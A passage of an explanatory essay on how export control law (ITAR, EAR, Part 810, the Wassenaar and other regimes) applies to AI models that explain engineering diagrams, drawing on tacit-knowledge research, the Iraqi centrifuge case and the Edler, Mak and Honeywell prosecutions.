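# When Explaining an Engineering Diagram Counts as Controlled Technical Assistance

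## The question and the rules behind it

Export control laws govern which goods, software and knowledge may leave a country or reach foreigners, and on what terms. They cover missiles and machine tools, the drawings for them and, in many cases, an engineer's help in understanding those drawings. Anyone with an account can now get this kind of help from AI models that read images, and the companies that build these models have to decide how much help they should give.

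Suppose a user uploads a dimensioned drawing of a seal for a rotating shaft, which gives the part's sizes and tolerances as well as its shape. The user asks what the part is and how it works. The model identifies it and explains that a spring presses two flat rings together, one turning and one still, so that fluid cannot escape along the shaft. A week later, the user returns and asks why a copy they machined leaks after a few minutes at speed. The model goes over the drawing again, asks how the rings were finished, and suggests what to change.

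At which answer did teaching become assistance? A supplier's catalogue is enough to name the part, and any mechanical engineering course could cover how it works. When the model helps with the leak, it applies skill to make one person's device work, which is what consulting engineers do for a fee. The request is worded the same whether the seal goes into a farm's water pump or the pump that feeds a rocket engine. The advice is harmless in the first case, but in the second, an American engineer might need the government's permission before giving it to a foreign customer.

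### How export control works

Most trade needs no permission. Governments publish lists of items that concern them, and a listed item needs a license, or official permission for the transfer, if it meets the technical specifications in its entry. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says that states also apply "catch-all" controls to unlisted items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for the means of delivering them, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

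The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules for dual-use items, which are civil items with military uses. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism for gravity meters. The exporter then checks a chart that lists countries against reasons for control. An X where the destination and a reason meet means that the shipment needs a license, unless a written exception applies. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry are classed as EAR99, and the exporter still has to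 check them against the rules on embargoed countries, barred recipients and forbidden uses.

Exporters do this classification themselves, and a mistake does not excuse them from needing a license. Anyone in doubt can ask BIS for a classification. The rules are less burdensome than their length suggests, since BIS's *General Information* states that "a relatively small percentage" of exports need a license application.

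Control lists include knowledge because a buyer who cannot get a machine may settle for the means of making it. A government that stopped a shipment of guidance units but let the production drawings through would delay the buyer but leave them with instructions for making the units. The United Nations Security Council accepted this reasoning in Resolution 1540 of 2004. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/821* (2021) records that the resolution obliges all states to control "related materials, equipment and technology" to help prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

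The form of the knowledge makes little difference. BIS's published definition of "technology" includes blueprints, diagrams, tables and spoken remarks, as well as what a visitor learns by looking at equipment. The knowledge also does not have to cross a border. If an engineer in Ohio briefs a foreign colleague in the same room, the EAR treats the briefing as an export to the colleague's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

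These rules are hard to enforce because a conversation does not pass through customs. Authorities depend instead on audits and digital forensics, as SIPRI points out, and some companies and researchers do not realize that they are exporters. General engineering principles and published information mostly fall outside the rules, because otherwise every lecture attended by a foreign student would need a license.

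### The American rules and the international lists

Three sets of American rules matter most for engineering diagrams. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List and related information and services. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other items. They are associated with dual-use goods, but they also cover purely civilian items and some military ones that do not warrant control under the ITAR.

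The Department of Energy has its own nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 810. It applies to people under US jurisdiction who take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing among the activities the rule covers. A general authorization already covers many transfers to listed countries, so an American company may give commercial reactor designs to a French one and report it afterwards. Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy for any destination.

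These rules rest partly on lists that supplier states draw up together. Four informal groups do this work, and BMWET's *Dual Use*, a guide from Austria's economy ministry, sets out how they divide the field:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement deals with conventional arms and the dual-use goods that go into them.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with items for the nuclear fuel cycle or for nuclear weapons.
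- The Missile Technology Control Regime deals with missiles and other unmanned means of delivery.
- The Australia Group deals with items that could serve chemical or biological weapons.

The four export control regimes do not issue licenses. Their members agree on control lists, and each government then writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The Australia Group (2026) restated that principle at its June plenary in Paris, where it counted 42 countries and the European Union as participants.

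In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 controls dual-use items. Its annex, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), combines the international export control groups' dual-use lists into one that binds every member state. The regulation's full title names technical assistance alongside exports and brokering.

The control lists change, and recently they have diverged between countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites. Its 42 members also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer thought had any military significance. But Russia is one of the 42, and a single member can block a change. According to SIPRI, Russian vetoes on several proposed additions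 led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt controls outside the group. If a company's model answers users in a hundred countries, the same explanation can therefore concern an item that is listed in only some of them.

### Technical data and technical assistance

Wassenaar, as quoted by SIPRI, defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This information takes the form of technical data or technical assistance, and most of the difficulty with explaining diagrams is in distinguishing between the two.

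Technical data is material that one party gives another, such as blueprints, plans, diagrams, formulae and manuals. A drawing of a gearbox has the same content whoever holds it, and an expert can compare that content with a list. Technical assistance is something one party does for another. The Part 810 definition, in the copy on CustomsMobile, lists its forms as instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services. The EU's sanctions on Russia use a similar definition, which includes verbal help, according to *What does "technical assistance" mean?* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. An engineer who visits a foreign workshop, watches the gearbox being assembled and tells the fitters what they are doing wrong has given assistance, even without bringing any papers, and what the engineer contributes depends on the problems the workshop is having.

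The vocabulary varies from rule to rule, and the same word can be broader in one than in another.

| Rule | Term for knowledge handed over | Term for help given |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar lists | Technical data | Technical assistance |
| ITAR | Technical data | Defense service |
| EAR | Technology | No separate term in the definition; other provisions restrict Americans' support for weapons programs |
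| Part 810 | Technology, technical data | Assistance |
| EU dual-use regulation | Technology | Technical assistance |

Under the ITAR, a company with a license to send technical data abroad may not use that license to provide technical assistance unless the State Department has approved it, according to Lexaris' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. A license to send a drawing therefore does not by itself allow the company to help the recipient build from it.

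The two categories still overlap, and a single conversation can fall into both. Assistance under Part 810 may involve a transfer of technical data. Under the ITAR, giving controlled technical data to a foreign person is itself one kind of defense service, according to *Defense service* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

In the shaft seal example, the user supplied the drawing, so the model provided no document that the user lacked. But the model's sentences are also information, and if they concern a controlled item, they may be technical data in their own right. Its diagnosis of the leak also looks very much like consulting. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that future models could give an adversary an "on-demand technical consultant" that revises and troubleshoots designs. The article also notes that neither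 the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on how their rules apply to a model's answers. Developers have had to work from definitions that officials wrote with human engineers in mind.

### Uplift

People who work on AI safety usually analyze the same conversation differently, in terms of uplift. Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what that person could do without it. The baseline includes textbooks, search engines, knowledgeable friends and other AI models. The model gave little uplift if the user with the leaking seal would have found the fault in an afternoon with a maintenance manual, but it may have given a lot if they had been stuck for a year and had nobody to ask.

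Export law depends mostly on what someone transferred, to whom and for what use, whereas safety policy depends on what difference the transfer made. A transfer can therefore raise concerns under one and not the other. If an employee sends a foreign specialist an unpublished drawing of a controlled part, the employee may have broken the law even if the specialist could have worked out every dimension alone and so gained almost nothing. If a model gathers scattered facts from published sources and arranges them for a novice with bad intentions, the novice may gain a great deal even though no control list covers any of the individual facts. Whether arranging the facts can itself make the answer controlled is contested. The Department of Energy warns that an unpublished interpretation of public information may fall under Part 810.

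Export law makes some allowance for what people could get anyway. It exempts published information, and under its foreign availability provisions, BIS can lift or change a control when comparable items are on sale from other countries. Foreign availability is close to a baseline of what people could get anyway, but officials apply it case by case to classes of items, not to the person asking. Just Security notes that nobody designed these provisions with foreign AI models in mind.

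A specialist can check an answer against a control list without knowing anything about the user's skill, but the result may be a poor guide to how dangerous the answer is. Uplift is more closely tied to danger, but it cannot be judged from the answer alone. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, and deciding what the second group may use. A developer cannot substitute one test for the other, because evidence that an answer gives no uplift does not replace a license, and a lawful answer can still be reckless.

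A developer that wants to decide what to allow in conversations like the one about the seal has to settle several questions in order. The first is what a diagram already shows and what an explanation adds, since only the addition comes from the model. The developer can then ask when the content of that addition is controlled, when helping is controlled even though the facts are public, and how far the exemptions for published facts and general principles extend when a model combines them in a new way. The same words may be lawful for one person and not for another, so the developer also has to consider who is asking, for what purpose, and how much the helper knows about either. The next question is whether a model's answer is an export in the first place, since all of the legal analysis depends on it. After the legal questions, the developer has to work out how to measure what an explanation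 adds to a user's ability, and what to do when experts, companies and officials disagree about the result, as they did over the June 2026 order against the AI developer Anthropic. With these questions settled, the developer can write a rule that a model and its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, can apply to the next drawing a stranger uploads.

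## What a diagram shows and what an explanation adds

Suppose the leaking seal from the opening example belongs to a farm's electric water pump. The company that designed the pump will have made several drawings of it, because an electrician needs to know where the wires go, a machinist needs sizes, and a fitter needs to see how the parts fit together on the shaft. The company also knows things about the pump that aren't in any of the drawings.

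### The kinds of diagram

*Introduction to the Types of Drawings, Views, and Perspectives* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, lists five categories of engineering drawing: piping and instrument drawings, electrical schematics, electronic schematics, logic diagrams, and drawings for fabrication and construction. A slightly different division, based on how much of the finished machine each drawing specifies, is more useful for judging explanations.

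| Kind of diagram | What it records about the water pump | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Block diagram | The main units (power supply, controller, motor, pump, tank) and what passes between them | Nearly every size, material and component |
| Circuit schematic | The electrical components, their values and their connections | Where the components sit, how hot they get, why the designer chose those values |
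| Piping and instrumentation diagram | Pipes, valves and sensors, and which sensor controls which valve | Distances and heights, and the shape of anything inside the pump |
| Dimensioned production drawing | The shape, sizes, tolerances, material and surface finish of one part | How to make the part, and why the tolerances are as tight as they are |
| Assembly drawing | How the parts fit together, usually with a parts list | How to make each part, and often the order of assembly and the final adjustments |

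A tolerance is the amount by which a finished size may differ from the stated one. Suppose a pump's production drawings allow a gap of 0.3 millimeters between the impeller (the spinning wheel that moves the water) and the ring around its inlet, but do not include the reason for that figure. If the gap is much wider, water slips back through it and the pump loses pressure, and if it is much narrower, the wheel may rub when the shaft bends slightly under load. A machinist who does not know this cannot tell whether 0.35 millimeters would work.

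A drawing usually omits the method of manufacture too. By convention, it defines the finished part and leaves the method to the workshop, since a foundry and a machine shop may make the same impeller in different ways. Cutting speeds, the order of the cuts and how the part is clamped go on separate process sheets, if anyone writes them down. Inspection plans and repair records are also separate documents, so an uploaded drawing rarely contains everything the maker knows about the machine.

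### From naming a part to diagnosing a failed one

Imagine giving an engineer the pump's production and assembly drawings and asking for progressively more help with them.

The engineer can start by naming the object, a centrifugal pump. This adds only a name, but the person can use it to find published material about such pumps. The engineer can then explain the symbols, such as the mark for surface finish or the code for a screw thread. Drafting standards define these symbols, so they mean the same thing on every drawing that follows those standards. DOE's *Engineering Symbology, Prints, and Drawings* (1993) teaches operators and maintenance staff at nuclear facilities to read drawings this way, and anyone can download it.

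The engineer might then explain that the impeller flings water outward and the casing slows it down, which turns its speed into pressure. This is textbook physics and applies to every pump of the type. The drawing illustrates the principle, and almost any other pump drawing would have done as well.

Inferring a missing value is different because the answer concerns this particular pump. Suppose a stain hides the impeller's diameter, but the notes give a motor speed *n* of 2,900 revolutions per minute and a maximum lift *H* of 20 meters. A rough textbook rule sets the maximum lift equal to *u*²/2*g*, where *u* is the speed of the impeller's rim and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The rim speed is then √(2*gH*), or about 20 meters per second, and the diameter is 60*u*/(π*n*), or about 130 millimeters. Real pumps depart from the rule, so an engineer would treat this as a first guess,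 but the person now has a dimension that was not on the page. If a company had blacked out the diameter before sharing the drawing, the calculation would have partly revealed what it meant to hide.

Finding errors in a diagram takes some knowledge of what the designer intended. For example, the arrow for the motor's rotation may conflict with the curve of the impeller's vanes. A pump built that way would deliver less water than it should, but the drawing alone doesn't show which one is wrong. An engineer who reports no errors also adds information, by giving someone with a drawing of doubtful origin a reason to trust it.

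To turn the drawing into a manufacturing plan, the engineer has to make choices that the designer left open. The impeller could be cast or machined from a solid block. The engineer also has to decide which face to cut first, so that later cuts have a true surface to measure from, and when to stop and inspect. Most of the plan comes from the engineer's experience of making other things.

The last request comes when the finished pump runs well for ten minutes and then loses pressure. Nothing on the drawing explains this, because the cause is probably a difference between the drawing and what the workshop built, or a mistake in installing it. The engineer asks what the pump sounds like, whether the inlet pipe is airtight and whether the seal is hot, and uses each reply to rule something out. The engineer then connects the symptoms the builder describes to a cause and suggests what to try next,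 which may save weeks of trying things at random.

Each of these acts requires the engineer to supply more information than the one before, and how much more depends on the diagram. If someone asks for a manufacturing plan and provides a complete set of production drawings, the engineer only has to supply the method, but if they provide a block diagram, the engineer also has to design the pump.

However, the ladder is not a ranking of danger. A skilled machinist who has found an unlabeled part may need only its name, while someone without a lathe can do little with a complete manufacturing plan.

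### Tacit knowledge and the copying of nuclear weapons

If drawings leave out so much, a person who obtains them may still be far from building a working machine. Historians and sociologists have tested this idea most thoroughly on nuclear weapons, because more than one country tried to copy a design that had already worked elsewhere.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that developing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. They thought that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, a later team would have to do something closer to reinventing the weapon than copying it. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* uses cycling as an example. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot describe how they do it, so they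 teach children by showing them and letting them make mistakes.

MacKenzie and Spinardi first point out that the original designers badly misjudged the work. In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six theorists could solve the design problems. Another physicist, Eugene Wigner, advised a friend not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory because the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. As MacKenzie and Spinardi later recounted in The Independent, the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

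MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. According to one, a new designer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but gave up. Although the laboratories had detailed specifications for every part, production plants in the late 1980s still sent designers at one laboratory 150 to 200 queries a month about each weapon system, asking whether a particular nick or scratch mattered. The farm pump's machinist has the same problem when deciding whether an extra twentieth of a millimeter matters.

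Countries that had detailed knowledge of a bomb design still needed years of work to use it. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it and spied for Moscow. Even with Stalin's full backing, the team took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Its leader said that the Soviet scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and a manual that they had compiled from memory. It took five years, and by then its designers had changed the design twice. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and the Pakistanis reportedly spent several years mastering part of it. One official said that having instructions doesn't guarantee success on the first attempt.

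Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. These countries had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the weapon, and the authors concede that nobody can separate the time spent on each. Many of the interviewees were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them reason to stress the value of experience. The first test in every country that followed the United States also seems to have worked, which counts against the view that the essential skill cannot be conveyed in documents.

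MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the scientists at Los Alamos may have lacked only ordinary written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, and not a skill that can't be put into words. They think the record points the other way, but they call this conclusion tentative because historians had not studied the question directly. This concession matters more for AI models, because a model can't pass on the feel of a machine tool but can immediately apply a metallurgy textbook to a physicist's problem. If the scientists mostly lacked written knowledge, the history is less reassuring about explanations than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests.

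### The German centrifuge specialists in Iraq

The same people supplied Iraq's centrifuge program with both drawings and advice, so the case shows the two together. A gas centrifuge spins at high speed to enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, for weapons. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security on exportcontrols.info, reconstructs the affair from trial evidence and interviews with both sides.

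Iraq started in 1987 with an unclassified, decades-old American centrifuge design, and within a year it was struggling to make the parts and run the test machines. A German supplier, H+H Metalform, then brought in Walter Busse, a retired manufacturing specialist from MAN New Technology. Busse recommended his colleague Bruno Stemmler, who knew how the machines behaved in operation. In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a stack of papers 20 to 30 centimeters thick, which included classified drawings of a much better centrifuge.

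The two men then spent long sessions explaining the drawings and discussing how to build a working model. They also gave help unrelated to the drawings, such as telling the Iraqis what kinds of machine tools to buy and which companies sold them. Stemmler fixed a fault in a test rig fairly easily, a repair that exportcontrols.info calls mundane but that cleared a bottleneck in the program. When he could not answer a question, he looked for someone who could. He was sometimes wrong and had forgotten a lot, but one Iraqi expert said that even his inaccurate answers helped the team analyze its problems.

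Karl Heinz Schaab, a technician who had also worked at MAN, joined them in 1989. In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, Schaab (2001) recalls making sketches by hand so that the Iraqis could follow what Stemmler was describing. He also taught them a technique that he considered simple but had to repeat "over and over again", which he later attributed to their fear of making a mistake. His hosts once showed him an assembly drawing and asked whether the machine was an old type or a new one. He replied that, as far as he knew, German industry still used it. This answer gave the Iraqis a reason to keep working from that drawing, even though it contained no dimensions.

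The Iraqis told interviewers that the drawings and documents were Stemmler's most significant contribution, but according to exportcontrols.info, much of what he told them was as valuable as the documents. The Iraqis' long struggle with an older, inferior centrifuge also helped them recognize what was good about the new designs. Senior members of the program said that without that experience, the designs "might have looked strange."

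In 1999, a German court had to assess the value of documents by themselves when it tried Schaab for treason. He and Stemmler had sold the Iraqis a set of classified documents on a more advanced centrifuge for 100,000 marks. Schaab pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence, most of which he did not have to serve. According to exportcontrols.info, the court held that the documents were of considerable technical value to Iraq but did not provide enough knowledge to develop and manufacture a centrifuge. Almost every sheet carried the lowest classification or none, but the prosecutors persuaded the court that the set as a whole belonged at a higher level.

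Stemmler correctly said that it is a "long distance from design to a practical machine," but a drawing that isn't enough to build a machine can still be the most important thing a program receives. He also used the point as an excuse. The case study lists the claim that Iraq could never have built a centrifuge anyway among the Germans' self-justifications, and at other times Stemmler believed that he had improved the Iraqi design.

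Allied bombing began in January 1991, less than two and a half years after Stemmler arrived with his papers. By then the Iraqi centrifuges had not produced any significant amount of enriched uranium, but the team had run single machines for many months, and inspectors believed it was close to building and operating a centrifuge with confidence. No one knows how far Iraq would have got with the papers but without the visits.

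### Rebuilding from documents alone

People who doubt that tacit knowledge offers much protection can point to the same Soviet bomb. No one on the Soviet team had worked on the American project. Using documents and its own abilities, the team built a device very close to the original, and it worked the first time. The documents saved the team little experimental work, but they gave it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

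According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, readers can fill in what a set of instructions leaves out if they come from a technical culture similar to the writers'. An experienced pump maker has seen dozens of gaps like the 0.3-millimeter one and does not need it explained. An explanation adds little for such a reader, who already knows what the drawing omits. Iraq relied on this kind of knowledge when it wanted parts for fifty prototype centrifuges. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how Iraq gave four outside suppliers drawings of individual components and asked them to make the parts.

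Skilled workshops have limits too. H+H Metalform specialized in building machines that form thin-walled metal tubes, but even with Busse's advice it could not make one important part as precisely as the Iraqis needed. Busse had met the same difficulty at MAN, where the staff kept and prized the first acceptable example.

The historian Michael Aaron Dennis takes a middle position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop, so he calls the lack of it a "show slower". In his view, a country with money, time and a civilian nuclear industry will eventually build a weapon. This means the adviser mainly saves the program time, which leaves governments less time to notice it and respond.

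Dennis also points out that what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that anyone with the money can buy, and laboratories now train people to run it.

Engineering drawings have gone through a similar change. A machinist working from a paper drawing of the pump's impeller has to work out the cuts. A modern manufacturing file can hold a three-dimensional model with tolerances attached to each surface, along with the cutting tool's path, its speed and the order of operations. Because such a file already contains much of the manufacturing plan, an explanation adds less at that step, and a leaked file discloses more than a leaked paper drawing would. A company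 that judges its digital files by the standard of paper drawings will underestimate how much they reveal.

Even so, the file suits one machine, one set of tools and one grade of metal. A workshop with a different machine has to adapt it. Tools also wear, and castings come out with bubbles in them. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that computer-controlled machine tools do not entirely remove the need for skilled machinists. They treat Iraq as a test of whether a country can buy substitutes for that skill. Iraq had the published literature, relevant software and a good deal of precision equipment from Western companies, but a shortage of skilled people still held it back.

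Part of what those people lacked was practice, which nobody could have sent them in writing. Stemmler expected to spend many months in Iraq running experiments with them on one process alone, because it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process." But much of the help they did receive could have been written down, such as which design was current, which company to buy from, and where a fault probably was. The Germans gave this advice in person because no one had written it down for Iraq. This is the part of an expert's help that an AI model could in principle give a stranger who uploads a drawing.

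## When the content of an explanation is controlled

Whether export law controls advice like the German specialists' depends mainly on what the information is for and which item it concerns, not on whether someone says or draws it.

### The definitions

The ITAR's definition, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical data*, covers information "required" for any one of ten activities involving a military item, including design, manufacture, operation, testing, repair and modification. It also covers classified information about military items, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to a military item. Those clauses don't include the word "required", so a classified fact about a missile is technical data even if nobody needs it to build one.

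The ITAR's definition of technical data lists blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, instructions and documentation as forms the data can take. Diagrams and speech are not on the list, but the list is only illustrative, and the ITAR's separate rule on releases covers spoken exchanges with foreign persons. The definition excludes public information, commonly taught engineering principles, general descriptions of a system and basic marketing information about what it does. An engineer can therefore usually explain a block diagram of a military radio at the level of a sales brochure.

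The EAR's definition of technology, in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, covers information "necessary" for developing, producing, using or maintaining an item, and it mentions both diagrams and speech. The MTCR handbook, which sets out the missile regime's lists, also mentions diagrams.

Information can be technology under the EAR without needing a license. The Wassenaar Arrangement's General Technology Note, which governments copy into their own lists with some changes, limits controls to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Under the note, that technology stays controlled even when someone uses it for an unlisted product. The note exempts the minimum technology that customers need to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has approved.

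### The "required" test

Under the EAR, BIS limits "required" to the portion of a technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions," which is narrower than the word's everyday meaning.

BIS illustrates this with an imaginary product X, which the control list covers if it operates at 400 megahertz (MHz) or above. Production techniques A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach no more than 399 MHz, but adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are therefore "required" technology and form the controlled portion.

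Suppose a user uploads the circuit schematic of a signal generator that uses two unpublished techniques to keep its signal steady at higher frequencies. An engineer doesn't need a license for the generator's technology to explain the soldering method, board layout or power supply filtering to a foreign customer, although the rules on embargoed countries and forbidden uses still apply. An explanation of either unpublished technique is controlled, and whether it needs a license depends on where the customer is.

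Soldering (A) is necessary in the ordinary sense, because nobody can build X without it. But a manufacturer needs it just as much for a version that runs at 100 MHz, and it doesn't specifically help the product get past the threshold. The same is true of most of what an engineer might say about the schematic. If a page of explanation covered A, B and C but included one sentence about D, only that sentence would be controlled.

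The explanation doesn't have to be complete to be controlled, either. An engineer who explains D and withholds E has not told the customer how to reach 400 MHz, but the customer may already have E, and BIS's example treats both techniques as required.

Different products can also share required technology. If the maker of an unlisted 300 MHz generator uses D to reduce noise, an explanation of D remains controlled even though the drawing shows only that generator. An AI developer that screened uploads by checking whether the pictured item was listed would miss this case.

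Most real technology is more complicated than the example, which also gives no figure for A, B, C and D without E. If those four reached 400 MHz without E, it would be hard to argue that E was required. Engineers could also disagree about whether D is one technique or several, some of them commonplace. Applying the test requires knowing what the product could do without each technique, which a drawing seldom shows. Like a measurement of uplift, the test makes a with-and-without comparison, but of products rather than people.

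Some entries set no numerical threshold. BIS gives the example of an entry that covers military aircraft because they are specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" then counts as required technology, "regardless of significance." An explanation of a minor bracket could qualify if the bracket existed only because the aircraft was military, but an explanation of riveting that applied equally to an airliner would not.

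The phrase "peculiarly responsible" also helps determine whether a part is controlled, since many entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed machine. BIS uses a garage door opener to show the limits of the phrase. Someone could use the opener to signal an explosive charge, but BIS places it outside the entry for equipment that sets off such charges because its designers gave it no properties special to that task. BIS looks for a "direct and proximate causal relationship" between a property and the controlled function, and the possibility of misuse does not establish one.

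In the opening example of the leaking shaft seal, the seal's spring would not by itself meet the definition of "specially designed", because BIS excludes springs, washers and bushings whatever their shape. The complete seal could also be excluded if a manufacturer already produces it for ordinary farm pumps and the rocket pump uses one with the same function, performance, form and fit. If the rocket pump needs a seal of its own, this exclusion doesn't apply. The user's drawing may look much the same in both cases, and it may not show which other machines use the part.

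### Development, production and use

The EAR and the General Technology Note also sort technology by the stage of a product's life it serves. An entry may control the technology for producing an item but not for using it, so an engineer has to know which stage a question concerns.

| Stage | What BIS includes | A question about the drawings of product X |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Everything before serial production, such as design analysis, layouts and the testing of prototypes | Why did the designer lay out the board this way, and would another layout work? |
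| Production | Product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance | In what order should a factory assemble and test the units? |
| Use | Operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing | How does the owner install and run a unit, keep it working and eventually rebuild it? |

The general BIS definition of "use" joins six activities with "and", so information must serve all six to meet it. Instructions for replacing a worn bearing in a controlled machine concern only repair, so they are not "use" technology. A full set of operating and overhaul manuals might meet the definition.

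Officials who want to control a single activity can name it in the entry. Under BIS's note to the definition, only the activities named in the entry then count. The EAR entry for military aircraft technology lists operation, repair and the others as alternatives, so an explanation of one repair can fall under it. The general definition lets owners of less sensitive equipment get routine help, and the specific entries remove that freedom where officials think one activity matters enough to control. The ITAR has no default that leaves routine help uncontrolled, and information required for one repair of a military item is technical data.

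The same advice can belong to different stages, depending on how the user got the part. If the user had bought the leaking seal from a supplier, advice on fixing the leak would concern maintenance or repair. But the user machined a copy, so the advice concerns either testing a prototype, which BIS counts as development, or a manufacturing fault, which belongs to production. BIS also treats a modified design as a new item. If the model suggests a different ring, that suggestion is technology for developing or producing the new seal, even if the user thinks of the work as a repair.

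The "required" test still applies at each stage. The suggestion about the ring is controlled under a listed entry only if it is peculiarly responsible for something the entry controls. There is probably no such entry for the farm pump.

### The Edler case

The ITAR's definition uses the word "required" without a worked example. One of its main limits came from a court case in the 1970s. Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company data and technical assistance for tape wrapping, in which a machine builds up a part by winding tape around a form. The State Department refused to license the export, but Edler carried out the contract, partly while its applications were pending and partly after the refusal.

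A trial court convicted the company and Vernon Edler of exporting technical data without a license. According to Judge Ely's appeal opinion, the court fined the company $25,000. It sentenced Vernon Edler to two years, suspended on conditions that included ten weekends in custody.

When the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled on the case in 1978, it accepted that the government could control blueprints as well as weapons, because controlling equipment alone would have "negligible practical value." But it thought the trial court had read the regulations too broadly, and it ordered a new trial.

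The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) describes the narrower reading, which a court adopted to avoid seriously interfering with the exchange of scientific and technical information. Under this reading, the regulations covered only technical data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List." If the information had both peaceful and military applications, they applied only if the exporter also knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

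Tape wrapping has civil uses, so under this reading a general account of how the machine works would have been a weak basis for a conviction, and instructions for wrapping a particular rocket part a much stronger one. The appeal judges left it to the court at the new trial to decide which kind of information Edler had sent and what the firm knew about its customer.

The Justice Department's lawyers doubted that so much should depend on the recipient's intentions. They thought the danger came from the technical capacity an adviser creates abroad, since a foreign company with peaceful plans can change them after learning the technique. They also thought a different rule might suit data with no civil application. Still, they concluded that the government could not generally require a license from a university lecturer, or from an engineer talking with foreign friends, merely because someone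 might take the information abroad and use it to make weapons. They distinguished these cases from Edler's agreement to help a particular foreign firm. A model that answers a stranger's question about a drawing fits neither case well, because it has not agreed to help a foreign manufacturer, but its answer is far more specific to one person's problem than a lecture would be.

In 2012 the same court held that the law by then met the limits the court had set in Edler. Judge Smith (2012), in *United States v. Mak*, pointed to the exceptions for published material and to the requirement that prosecutors prove a willful violation. Chi Mak was an engineer at a Navy contractor. Agents seized a disc of encrypted files as his brother was about to board a flight to Hong Kong. Mak had written two of the documents at issue, one about a quieter electric drive for warships and submarines and one about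 solid-state power switches. The court upheld his conviction by a jury. He received a sentence of 293 months on all his counts.

Mak had objected that the government certified his documents as technical data only months after his arrest. Smith answered that the Munitions List covers categories, and that officials could not list every qualifying document. The certification confirmed that the documents were already technical data when Mak tried to export them. By the same reasoning, an explanation that a model composes for the first time can be technical data even though no official has ever seen it, so a developer can't wait for officials to list the prohibited explanations.

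The trial also shows that a court may treat "required" loosely. The judge told the jury to accept that the information in both documents was required for military items, and left the jury to decide whether the information was public and whether Mak had acted willfully. One of the instructions used "necessary" instead of "required". Under the EAR, that wording would also cover techniques A, B and C, which are necessary to make product X but not required. The appeal wasn't decided on the difference between the two words, so the case doesn't settle the point, but an exporter has little reason to rely on the 400 MHz example when the item is military.

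### Honeywell's engineering prints

In Edler, the firm supplied both data and assistance. Honeywell, an American defense contractor, settled with the State Department in 2021 over drawings alone. Its employees had repeatedly sent prints of military parts to suppliers abroad, and according to FlightGlobal they did so to get price quotes. Torres Trade Law's *Important Takeaways For Exporters From Honeywell's Consent Agreement With DDTC* (2021) notes that the alleged violations involved no export of hardware.

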